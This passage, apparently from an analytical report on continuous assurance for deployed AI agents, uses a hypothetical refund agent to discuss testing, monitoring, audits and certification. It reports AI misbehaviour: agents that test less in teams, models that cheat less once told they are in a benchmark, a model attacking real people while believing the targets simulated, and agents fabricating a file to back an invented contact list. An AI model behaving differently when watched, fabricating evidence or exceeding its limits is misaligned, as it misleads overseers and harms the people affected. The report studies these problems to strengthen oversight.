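The agents therefore had to choose between missing patients and overspending. In one set-up a single agent did the whole job, and in the team set-up a manager agent divided it among eight programmers. The researchers ran most combinations of model and set-up about 30 times.

| Model | Change in share of sepsis cases caught, team compared with single agent |
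|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | −59 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −36 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −35 points |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | about −5 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about −1 point |

With 28 cases, a drop of 59 percentage points means missing 16 or 17 more patients. A company that tested one agent and deployed nine would have had no warning of the drop.

The results were quite different on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. So a buyer can't predict a team's behaviour from how a single agent behaves, or from the same team's results on another task.

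The main cause in the sepsis task seems to have been diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished software on real data and less likely to fix a harmful result when they saw one. Differences in testing and in noticing and fixing problems statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. In the news task, these differences consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. Giving one agent responsibility for safety and having the manager write a safety specification largely closed the gap in most cases.

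These experiments are limited because all five models are Anthropic's and the conflicting goals made the teams' choices look worse than they might in ordinary work. The teams had to miss one of the goals, so they didn't break a rule by doing so. But the result is not flattering to Anthropic, which employs two of the paper's four authors.

Reid and colleagues similarly conclude that agents which are each safe don't necessarily form a safe system. Their report doesn't measure how often groups of safe agents fail, but it includes a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from different companies share a workspace. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching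 for it, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real.

When Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups in mid-2026, they found that companies still rarely connect agents on purpose, with coding tools as the main exception. That makes the premise less urgent for many buyers today. But a company can end up in a multi-agent system without building one, because customers have started to use their own agents. If a customer's agent writes to the example retailer about a cracked kettle, the retailer's agent negotiates the refund with an agent the retailer hasn't tested.

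### Models that suspect a test

Many models can recognise a test. Hsu and Arnesen of OpenAI write in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026) that models often say they are being evaluated, guess at what the test measures and occasionally change their behaviour in response. Constantin reports in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026) that Neo Research found that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also recognise tests.

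Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. Recognition would also matter less if the model suspected it was being tested just as much during real work, since it would then have no reason to treat tests and real work differently. It matters for assurance if it changes the model's behaviour, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave a model a task that invited cheating. Adding one line, which described the environment as part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, cut the share of runs with cheating from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected the model's predecessor, which went from 57% to 53%. The author describes the work as very tentative, after only a couple of days of research.

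OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. All six models that Hsu and Arnesen compared did worse in safety tests than in similar situations in real use. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured shifted the results substantially, in one direction when the stated objective was correct and in the opposite direction when it was wrong. This may explain part of the disagreement, because peralice's extra line both announced a test and hinted at what it measured.

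A model that suspects it is being tested can also do harm outside a test. During testing at the British government's AI Security Institute in July 2026, a model tried to attack real people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated the incident in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, and in replications the model often reasoned that such targets were simulated.

Tests can make an agent look either safer or less safe than it is, so a buyer can't correct the measured failure rate by multiplying it by a fixed number. For the invented retailer, this weakens tests of the agent's model much more than tests of its gateway, because the gateway applies fixed rules and refuses a 350-euro refund whether or not the order is real.

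Monitoring an agent after release doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. Earlier, in May, *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, examined how audits before release, monitoring and investigations might all become harder.

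### Aviation and medicine also approve uncertain systems

One objection is that regulators have long approved systems whose failures nobody can fully predict. Aviation regulators expect an airliner's systems to fail catastrophically less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this through testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure. Engineers instead analyse the parts, add independent backups and show that several would have to fail together to cause a catastrophic failure.

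Nobody can yet divide a language model into parts with known failure rates, but a company can use the same method on the system around it. If a bad refund gets through only when the model requests it and both the gateway's rule and the payment system's cap fail, the retailer can get strong assurance without testing the model 450,000 times, provided the failures are independent. They wouldn't be independent if the gateway and the payment system read the limit from the same faulty setting.

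Medicine has the same sampling problem as the retailer. A drug trial with 3,000 patients can easily miss a side effect that occurs in one patient in 5,000, so regulators continue to collect reports after approving the drug. Rules for medical devices also account for change. Mirto and colleagues cite binding EU requirements to monitor devices after they go on sale, and final US guidance on "predetermined change control plans", in which a manufacturer sets out the changes it plans to make to AI software.

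These two fields show that uncertainty is no reason to refuse approval, but they are not evidence that approval alone is enough, because oversight in both continues after approval. Aviation authorities order repairs to aircraft they certified years earlier, and can ground every aircraft of a type.

### Human staff are unpredictable too

Companies let staff pay refunds without testing each person on 15,000 tickets. Reid and colleagues accept much of this comparison between staff and agents. Organisations already manage imperfect staff by limiting permissions, keeping records and making sure that no one can both request and approve an important action, and the same measures work for agents.

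The comparison is weaker in other respects. If one of 20 employees misunderstands the returns policy, about 5% of tickets are at risk, but if the retailer's agent misunderstands it, all 5,000 are, because copies of the same system handle every ticket. An agent can also make thousands of mistakes before a manager would notice an employee's first few, and the threat of dismissal doesn't deter it. On the other hand, the retailer can test an agent on the same difficult ticket a thousand times before deploying it, which it couldn't do with an employee.

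Reid and colleagues suggest that companies might assess an agent more like an apprentice, by gathering evidence over time. Employers interview people once, but they also supervise new staff, use probation periods and check the till. The comparison with staff is therefore a good reason not to demand perfect predictability from agents, but it doesn't justify relying on a single test.

### Narrow permissions can limit harm without a prediction

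This objection challenges the assumption that confidence has to come from predicting the agent's behaviour. It would be the strongest of the four if every harm had a price. Kaptein and colleagues support checks during operation, but they accept that access control is real enforcement. An agent without permission to send email can't send any, however its model behaves.

Spending limits work well if the retailer chooses the right ones. With a cap of 200 euros per order, the hypothetical agent could still pay out a million euros over 5,000 tasks in a day. If its refunds normally come to 80,000 euros a day, the payment system could also cap the daily total at 100,000. A completely faulty agent could then lose at most 100,000 euros before someone has to look at it. The retailer only has to test the cap to rely on that figure, and the cap is simple software that gives the same answer every time.

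No similar cap exists for harm that depends on what a message contains. The agent needs to send email to do its job, and each email could contain false advice or someone else's address. Limiting the number of emails would reduce the damage but also block legitimate replies. Rules on execution paths help prevent the agent from disclosing the address, but not from giving false advice.

Narrow permissions can also make an agent less useful. Reid and colleagues describe companies that restrict an agent until it fits a traditional risk assessment, which leaves them with narrow, procedural uses. That may be a good outcome for a refund agent, but if an agent is supposed to handle whatever a finance department sends it, the restrictions could remove the reason for having it.

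The limits greatly reduce how much the retailer has to know about the agent's behaviour, but someone still has to check them after release. If a developer raises the daily cap before Christmas and forgets to lower it again, the cap in use is no longer the one that was tested.

### Sellers of platforms profit from the claim

Companies that sell continuous monitoring have an interest in the idea that one test isn't enough, and Kaptein and colleagues have links to one such vendor, Kyvvu. But firms that sell one-time audits and certificates have the opposite interest. The 3/n rule is a statistical result that holds regardless of who cites it, and much of the evidence comes from people who sell neither monitoring nor audits. The Australian government funded the report by Reid and colleagues, and Mirto and colleagues work at Italian universities and research bodies.

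Commercial interest matters more when vendors go from saying that a test isn't enough to saying that customers should buy their product. The second claim needs evidence that monitoring prevents harm that tests missed, and there is little of it. Ge and colleagues found many controlled evaluations of agents but much less evidence from sustained operation. A study that followed hundreds of approved agents for a year and counted the violations would be far more persuasive than another survey. OpenAI's comparison of tests with real use is a step towards such a study, and the six models it covered did better in real use than in the tests.

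### Useless, or insufficient alone

One-time assurance is still useful before launch. If the hypothetical retailer's agent completes 3,000 realistic, independent test tasks without a violation, the retailer can be 95% confident that it won't commit as many as ten violations a day under similar conditions. Tests of fixed controls are even more useful, because the gateway and the payment cap don't vary between runs or behave differently when tested, and a failed test gives an engineer a specific fault to fix.

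The weaker claim, that one-time assurance is not enough on its own, still holds despite the objections for agents that change and can do serious harm within their permissions. It doesn't require all five premises. Even if models became perfectly consistent and stopped reacting to tests, a result from March would describe the agent as it was in March, and the retailer would need a reason to believe that the result also applied to the agent in June. The claim therefore depends most on the premise that agents change after approval, which is also the premise that relies least on disputed experiments.

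One good test may be enough for an agent that can only read the returns policy and show the relevant paragraph to an employee, as long as the retailer runs a fixed copy of its model and nothing else changes. It is not enough for the refund agent. Caps can cover most of the risk from that agent's payments, but the risk from its 5,000 daily emails depends on how the model behaves with customers whom nobody included in the test.

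## Building assurance that continues after release

To rely on a March test in June, the retailer has to know which parts of the result later changes have made out of date. Continuous assurance keeps track of this in six steps:

1. State the claim that the evidence has to support.
2. List the evidence for each part of the claim.
3. Limit the agent's authority to what the evidence covers.
4. Monitor the agent in operation.
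5. Define the changes that trigger a reassessment.
6. Have someone independent check the result.

The claim "the agent is safe" is too vague to check. For the invented retailer's agent, the compliance officer could instead write, "With this model, these instructions and these five tools, the agent can't refund more than 200 euros on an order without approval, or more than 100,000 euros in a day. It misstates customers' rights in fewer than five emails a day."

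| Part of the claim | Evidence | Out of date when |
|---|---|---|
| No refund above 200 euros without approval | Test refunds at and around the limit | The rule, gateway or payment system changes |
| No more than 100,000 euros refunded in a day | Attempts to exceed the cap in a test copy of the payment system | The cap or payment system changes |
| Fewer than five emails a day that misstate customers' rights | 3,000 realistic test tickets without an error, each checked by a person | The model, instructions, tools, returns policy or mix of customers changes |

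The evidence should be records of what the agent did. In its *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, a start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) warns against relying on a model's written reasoning, which may not match the steps the model took. AIUC prefers records of inputs, tool calls, permissions, approvals and results.

The third step is to base the agent's authority on the table. If the evidence about emails goes out of date, an employee approves those emails until there is new evidence, but the agent can still pay refunds within the tested limits.

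### Choosing what triggers a reassessment

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* call for an independent audit at least once every 12 months and further assessments after significant changes.

AIUC lists changes that should prompt retesting, including a new model, prompt, tool, permission or data source, more customers, a new type of attack, or a near miss. The last three don't change the agent's hash, so someone has to watch for them separately. AIUC generally recommends repeating only the affected tests, provided the company can show that the change affected nothing else.

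A percentage threshold is a poor way to detect an increase in rare violations. AIUC's standard gives a 10% rise or fall in test performance as an example of a change that needs approval. If the retailer's agent went from one violation a day to ten, its share of tasks without a violation would fall only from 99.98% to 99.8%. The officer should therefore set a separate trigger for the number of serious violations.

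### When a supplier replaces the model

A supplier can replace a model for reasons unrelated to its quality. UiPath, which makes automation software, announced on 29 April in its release notes *2025.12.1* (2026) that it had changed the default model in one product for public-sector customers from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to GPT-4o, in line with guidance from the US executive branch. State and local customers not subject to that guidance could switch back. A customer that had tested its work only with the old model had to switch back or test again.

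Suppose the supplier of the hypothetical retailer's model gives 60 days' notice that it will withdraw it. Most of the evidence about refund limits remains valid, because the gateway applies the same rule to any model. The officer reruns the refund-limit tests anyway, in case the new model formats its calls differently.

The evidence about emails no longer applies, so staff run the same 3,000 tickets through the new model. Some products support this directly. UiPath's *December 2025* (2025) describes a feature that runs several model settings on the same test cases before a change goes live.

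The old model made no errors on these 3,000 tickets, but the new one made two. Both times, it told a customer with a faulty kettle that opened goods can't be returned. With two errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 6.3 in 3,000, or more than ten wrong emails a day, so the claim of fewer than five no longer holds.

An engineer corrects the instructions to fix the errors on two tickets, so repeating the same test tickets would prove little. Staff instead test the new model on 3,000 new tickets and find no errors, which brings the upper bound back to five a day. The retailer then gives the new model 250 tickets a day, with a 50-euro refund limit and an employee checking each email before it goes out. After 12 days without an error, the new model takes over the remaining tickets, and the retailer raises the refund limit in stages.

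If the supplier had changed the model without notice, the retailer might have first noticed when the old tickets it reruns each week got different answers. It would then have had to pause the agent or have people check thousands of emails a day. The retailer can reduce this risk by requiring notice in the contract and by testing a second supplier's model in advance.

### Trustworthy AI Posture

Two proposals from 2026 would automate parts of this work. *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (Lupo, Vo and Locke, 2026) borrows an idea from cybersecurity, where companies moved from periodic checklists to continuously measuring their controls against risk thresholds. The paper traces a path from a regulation to a claim, then to a risk or policy, a control, the evidence and an audit. The audit's findings go back to the people who govern the system.

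The basic unit is an "assurance object", which packages the steps for testing a claim so that software can run them repeatedly. Different tools produce evidence in different formats, so the framework converts each result to a success or a failure. It then combines the results for each claim, system and organisation. At the retailer, a refused test refund of 201 euros would count as a success for the refund claim, and the claim's result would count towards the agent's overall status. The rules are separate from the testing procedure, so a company could reuse the procedure under another country's laws.

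Lupo and colleagues built a benchmark to measure how well an assurance framework's structure supports continuous assurance, and used it to compare 13 existing frameworks. Their own framework reached Level 4, or "posture-ready", which is unsurprising because they designed the benchmark. They also applied the framework to a real product by mapping the Australian government's AI guardrails to a deployment of Microsoft 365 Copilot. But a structural score doesn't measure how many violations the framework would catch, how many alarms would be false or how quickly a company would recover.

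False alarms could be a serious problem if a single failed check failed the whole system. Suppose the retailer runs 40 independent checks each night and each one wrongly fails 1% of the time. At least one would fail on 33% of nights (1 − 0.99^40), even if nothing was wrong. The officer would soon ignore the overall status and look only at particular checks.

### A prototype for agents built by non-specialists

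*Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (Levy and Berger, 2026) discusses agents that office staff build without engineering training. It describes one in the legal department of a large aerospace company. When the agent began to handle sensitive work, someone asked how anyone would know if it stopped working correctly, and nobody knew.

Such an agent can fail while still producing fluent answers. If the retailer's agent searches an old copy of the returns policy, for example, it may confidently give customers last year's deadline. Levy and Berger would first map everything the agent depends on, then write a "readiness contract" with the minimum conditions for using it. For an agent that extracts information from documents, they suggest five:

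- The source documents are reachable.
- Typical searches return current material.
- The tools work and return the expected fields.
- The output has the required structure.
- The agent has a valid owner and someone to escalate problems to.

Software checks these conditions on a schedule and after relevant changes. If one fails, the software classifies the fault and sends the owner instructions for fixing it.

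The prototype is a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT with its own instructions. It assesses the evidence someone gives it and doesn't run continuously unless connected to a separate scheduler. Levy and Berger tried it on six scenarios, including a missing document, a tool error and an agent without an owner, and it reached the expected conclusion in all six. In two of them, the prototype reported that the evidence wasn't available instead of passing the agent.

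That is a useful habit, but six successes are weak evidence. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real faults, the prototype could get up to 39% of cases wrong. Levy and Berger wrote both the scenarios and the expected answers, so the sample wasn't random. They also did not measure what share of faults the prototype would detect, how often it would raise false alarms or how long recovery would take. The prototype runs on a language model, so an update could change the auditor's behavior as well as the agent's.

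The retailer can measure what these studies left out. Once a month, staff could secretly cut off a test copy of the agent from the returns policy, then time how long an alert takes to reach someone and how long the agent takes to work again. They could also count the alerts on nights when nothing was broken.

### Grading how independent an audit is

The last of the six steps calls for an independent check, but an auditor can be independent in some ways and not others. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades an audit from 0 to 3 on three questions.

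| Grade | Who controls the auditor? | What do the auditor's AI and the agent share? | Who could have altered the evidence unnoticed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators | Same model version, instructions, guardrails, tools and hosting | The agent, which wrote the evidence itself |
| 1 | A second team with the same managers | Different model version, but shared tools, guardrails or hosting | The company or its supplier, which controls the logs |
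| 2 | A separate organisation that the company pays | At most a cloud provider | Only someone who falsified a record before signing it |
| 3 | A body that a third party, such as a regulator, appoints and pays | No AI component, for example because the auditor uses fixed checks | Only someone who defeated the secure hardware that produced it |

The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three. If the retailer's internal audit team checks the refund agent with a second agent on the same model, using the supplier's logs, the audit gets 1, 0 and 1, so 0 overall. If the supplier won't disclose which model it uses, the second grade can't be higher than 1. A named person has to sign the opinion, whatever the grades.

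The argument for taking the lowest grade is that an attacker needs only one weakness. Even an auditor appointed by a regulator can miss a fault if the auditor's model has the same blind spot as the agent, or if someone has rewritten the log.

### Why two similar reviewers miss the same faults

Ghanem and Al-Bander use a standard formula for the chance that two reviewers, A and B, both miss a fault:

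P(both miss) = pApB + ρ√(pA(1 − pA)pB(1 − pB))

Here pA and pB are the chances that each reviewer misses the fault, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. If ρ is 0, they miss faults independently. If each misses 10%, the formula gives:

| Correlation | Calculation | Both miss |
|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0 | 0.01 + 0 × 0.09 | 1% |
| ρ = 0.5 | 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 | 5.5% |
| ρ = 1 | 0.01 + 1 × 0.09 | 10% |

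Out of 1,000 faults, the first reviewer misses 100. A second reviewer catches 90 of those if its misses are independent of the first's, 45 if the correlation between their misses is 0.5, and none if the correlation is 1.

Adding reviewers of the same kind provides less assurance than their number suggests. A panel of *n* reviewers with pairwise correlation ρ is equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent reviewers, so at ρ = 0.5 a panel of any size counts as no more than two. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided about two independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. Those judges scored generated text, so the correlation between auditors may differ.

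It is also unclear how many faults a large panel of reviewers would miss. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's model, a correlation of 0.44 means that 4.6% of faults would escape any number of similar reviewers. Taiko Toeda, who replicated their calculations, pointed out that the same correlation fits a model in which nine reviewers together miss only 0.94% of faults. Researchers would have to test panels of at least three reviewers to tell the two models apart.

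### What the 5.9% figure means

The paper's most striking number is that an ordinary internal audit of an agent finds and reports only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. No one measured this. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated it from two main assumptions about an audit like the retailer's:

- The second agent runs on the same model family, and 90% of its misses share a cause with the first agent's. It therefore catches only 9.9% of the faults the first agent missed.
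- The internal team reports 60% of the faults it catches.

0.099 × 0.60 = 5.9%

With other plausible values, the result ranges from 2.0% to 15.7%. The result excludes any faults that the human auditors would find themselves. For two of the four types of fault in the model, including an operator rewriting the log, the audit finds nothing, because the supplier's logs can't reveal them.

The same model gives these results for the type of fault each audit handles worst:

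| Audit | Three grades | Lowest | Missed faults found and reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, same model family, supplier's logs | 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Outside firm, same model family, tamper-evident logs | 2, 0, 2 | 0 | 8.9% |
| Internal team, different models plus fixed checks, records from secure hardware | 1, 3, 3 | 1 | 51.6% |
| Outside firm, different model family, tamper-evident logs | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 45.8% |

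On these assumptions, the retailer would gain much more from giving its internal team different technology than from paying an outside firm to use the agent's own model. The table also shows a weakness in using the lowest grade, because the internal team with grades of 1, 3 and 3 finds more faults than the outside firm with three 2s. But under a more cautious assumption about how much the fixed checks help, the internal team's figure falls to 30.6%, and the outside firm does better.

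The formula doesn't account for false findings, so it always favours more auditing, even if staff spend all day investigating them. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose planting known faults in agents to measure how well different auditors detect them. Until someone does this, the formula is a good reason to use a different model for the audit, but its percentages aren't reliable enough to set a budget.

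### What the AIUC-1 standard asks for

AIUC-1 is a private standard for AI agents that AIUC launched in 2025. Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, it applies to a particular agent. The July 2026 release has several requirements that would matter for the retailer:

- **D003, unsafe tool calls:** limit the agent to approved tools, check inputs before each call, cap transactions and log every call.
- **D004, testing of tool calls:** have outside experts test at least every three months whether the agent can take unauthorised actions.
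- **E004, accountability:** name an approver for changes such as a new model or a material change to the instructions.
- **E015, logs:** record enough to investigate incidents and explain what the agent did.

AIUC illustrates the standard with an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund. The company being audited shows the auditor the agent's tool permissions, transaction limits and call records, and a tester then tries to get the agent to exceed its permissions or limits. The report records the findings, the repairs and the remaining risk, and the company decides whether that risk is acceptable.

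This is much closer to what the retailer needs than a certificate for its management procedures. But the text lists some important measures, including human approval of sensitive actions and logs that reveal tampering, as things a company may do rather than should do. A certified agent's logs could therefore score only a 1 on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale. AIUC also describes the requirement for ways to intervene in real time, such as pausing the agent, as optional.

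The number of tests can also sound more impressive than it is. ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, says its agents underwent 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories. If the tests were evenly spread, each category had about 417. An agent that passed every test in a category could still fail up to 0.7% of similar tests (3 / 417). Many such tests are deliberate attacks, so this isn't the failure rate to expect with ordinary customers.

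### Who certifies and who pays

AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. Outside auditors accredited by AIUC, including the British standards body BSI and the audit firm Schellman, check each applicant's controls. Schellman says that it only assesses applicants, while AIUC also helps them fix gaps before testing them. AIUC may therefore test controls that it helped design.

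In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser points out that a company applying for AIUC-1 chooses its auditor and decides which agent to certify. He compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and ratings became inflated. AIUC also sells insurance for certified agents, and its founders argue that this gives them a reason to be strict, because they would lose money if those agents failed. The strength of that incentive depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears. If another insurer carried most of the risk and AIUC earned a commission, AIUC could have more reason to sell certificates than to avoid claims.

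AIUC discloses its commercial interest, and it told the Financial Stability Board that certificates should never replace a company's own judgement. It also warned that relying on a few assurance providers could cause "correlated false confidence". That warning would apply to AIUC too if most agents had certificates based on its tests.

Governance platforms have started to adopt the standard. On 22 September 2026, Credo AI announced that it was adding AIUC-1 to its platform. It said this would turn independent assurance into continuous governance and prepare customers for an audit. A platform can collect evidence between audits and alert the officer when a model changes, but a completed AIUC-1 checklist in the platform is the company's own assessment. A buyer should ask to see the certificate, check exactly which agent, model and tools it covers, and, as Zeltser advises, request evidence from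 the latest quarterly test. If the model has changed since that test, the buyer should also ask for the company's own test results with the new model.

### Singapore's guidance on agents

Singapore's government takes a different approach. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a statement from the Ministry of Digital Development and Information, introduced guidance for organisations that deploy agents. A government agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, wrote it. Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations* summarises its four steps:

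1. Assess the risks and limit the agent's powers.
2. Make people accountable at critical points.
3. Apply technical controls throughout the agent's life.
4. Help users act responsibly, through transparency and training.

Singapore's framework for agentic AI is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. The framework covers agents that an organisation buys as well as those it builds, so a supplier's certificate wouldn't relieve a retailer in Singapore of its own responsibility.

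AIUC-1 is more specific about evidence and how often to test, while Singapore's guidance is a better starting point for deciding what an agent should be allowed to do. The retailer could use the guidance to decide whether its agent needs to send free-form emails about legal rights. If approved templates would do, the retailer could avoid much of the testing. It could then use AIUC-1 to help collect evidence about the remaining risks.

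### What continuous assurance costs

Replacing the hypothetical retailer's model took three rounds of 3,000 checks, two on test tickets and one on live emails. At three minutes per check and 30 euros an hour, this took 450 hours and cost 13,500 euros. A company that refunds 80,000 euros a day can afford this a few times a year. A shop with 50 tickets a day would need 60 days to receive 3,000, so it would do better to keep a person approving each action.

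Levy and Berger recommend lighter checks for informal agents and stricter ones for agents in legal, financial or customer-facing work. Checks on changes to an agent can vary in the same way. Correcting a typo in the retailer's instructions might need only a few hundred automatic tests, while a new model needs all three rounds. The officer should define the levels of checking in advance, because a team in a hurry will be tempted to call every change minor.

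### Logs and models that the company can't inspect

Much of the evidence comes from the platform's own logs, and even tamper-evident logs can leave things out. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a company that recorded the contents of 3,413 web addresses. It had to exclude 82 because its software might have read only part of the content, and in 74 of those cases the software had stopped exactly at its size limit. A signature on an incomplete record would still be valid, so each record should state what it covers, what it leaves out and whether the software finished reading.

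Suppliers' models are harder to check, because a supplier may not say when it changes the model behind a bought agent. If the supplier won't name the model, an auditor also can't be sure of using a different one. Contracts can require suppliers to disclose both the model and any changes to it, but a small customer may have little bargaining power. Levy and Berger's prototype reports anything it can't verify as unknown. The retailer should do the same, and give an agent less authority if its model is unknown.

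### Monitoring that finds harm too late

Monitoring can also document harm without preventing it. Suppose the invented retailer's staff check a random 1% of the agent's 5,000 daily emails after it has sent them. They will catch only one wrong email in 100, so the agent will send an average of 100 wrong emails by the time they find the first. That average is the same whether the agent sends one wrong email a day or 50, but at one a day, finding the first takes an average of over three months. Checking 10% of emails would reduce the average to ten wrong emails but take 25 hours of work a day.

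A guardian agent that read every email before it went out would miss many of the same errors if it ran on a similar model. For the few subjects where a wrong answer does serious harm, such as a customer's legal rights, the retailer can have the gateway hold the email until an employee approves it. If 2% of emails concern those subjects, employees would have 100 emails to review each day, which would take five hours. The gateway may miss some of these emails, so staff should spend part of their random checks on the ones it let through.
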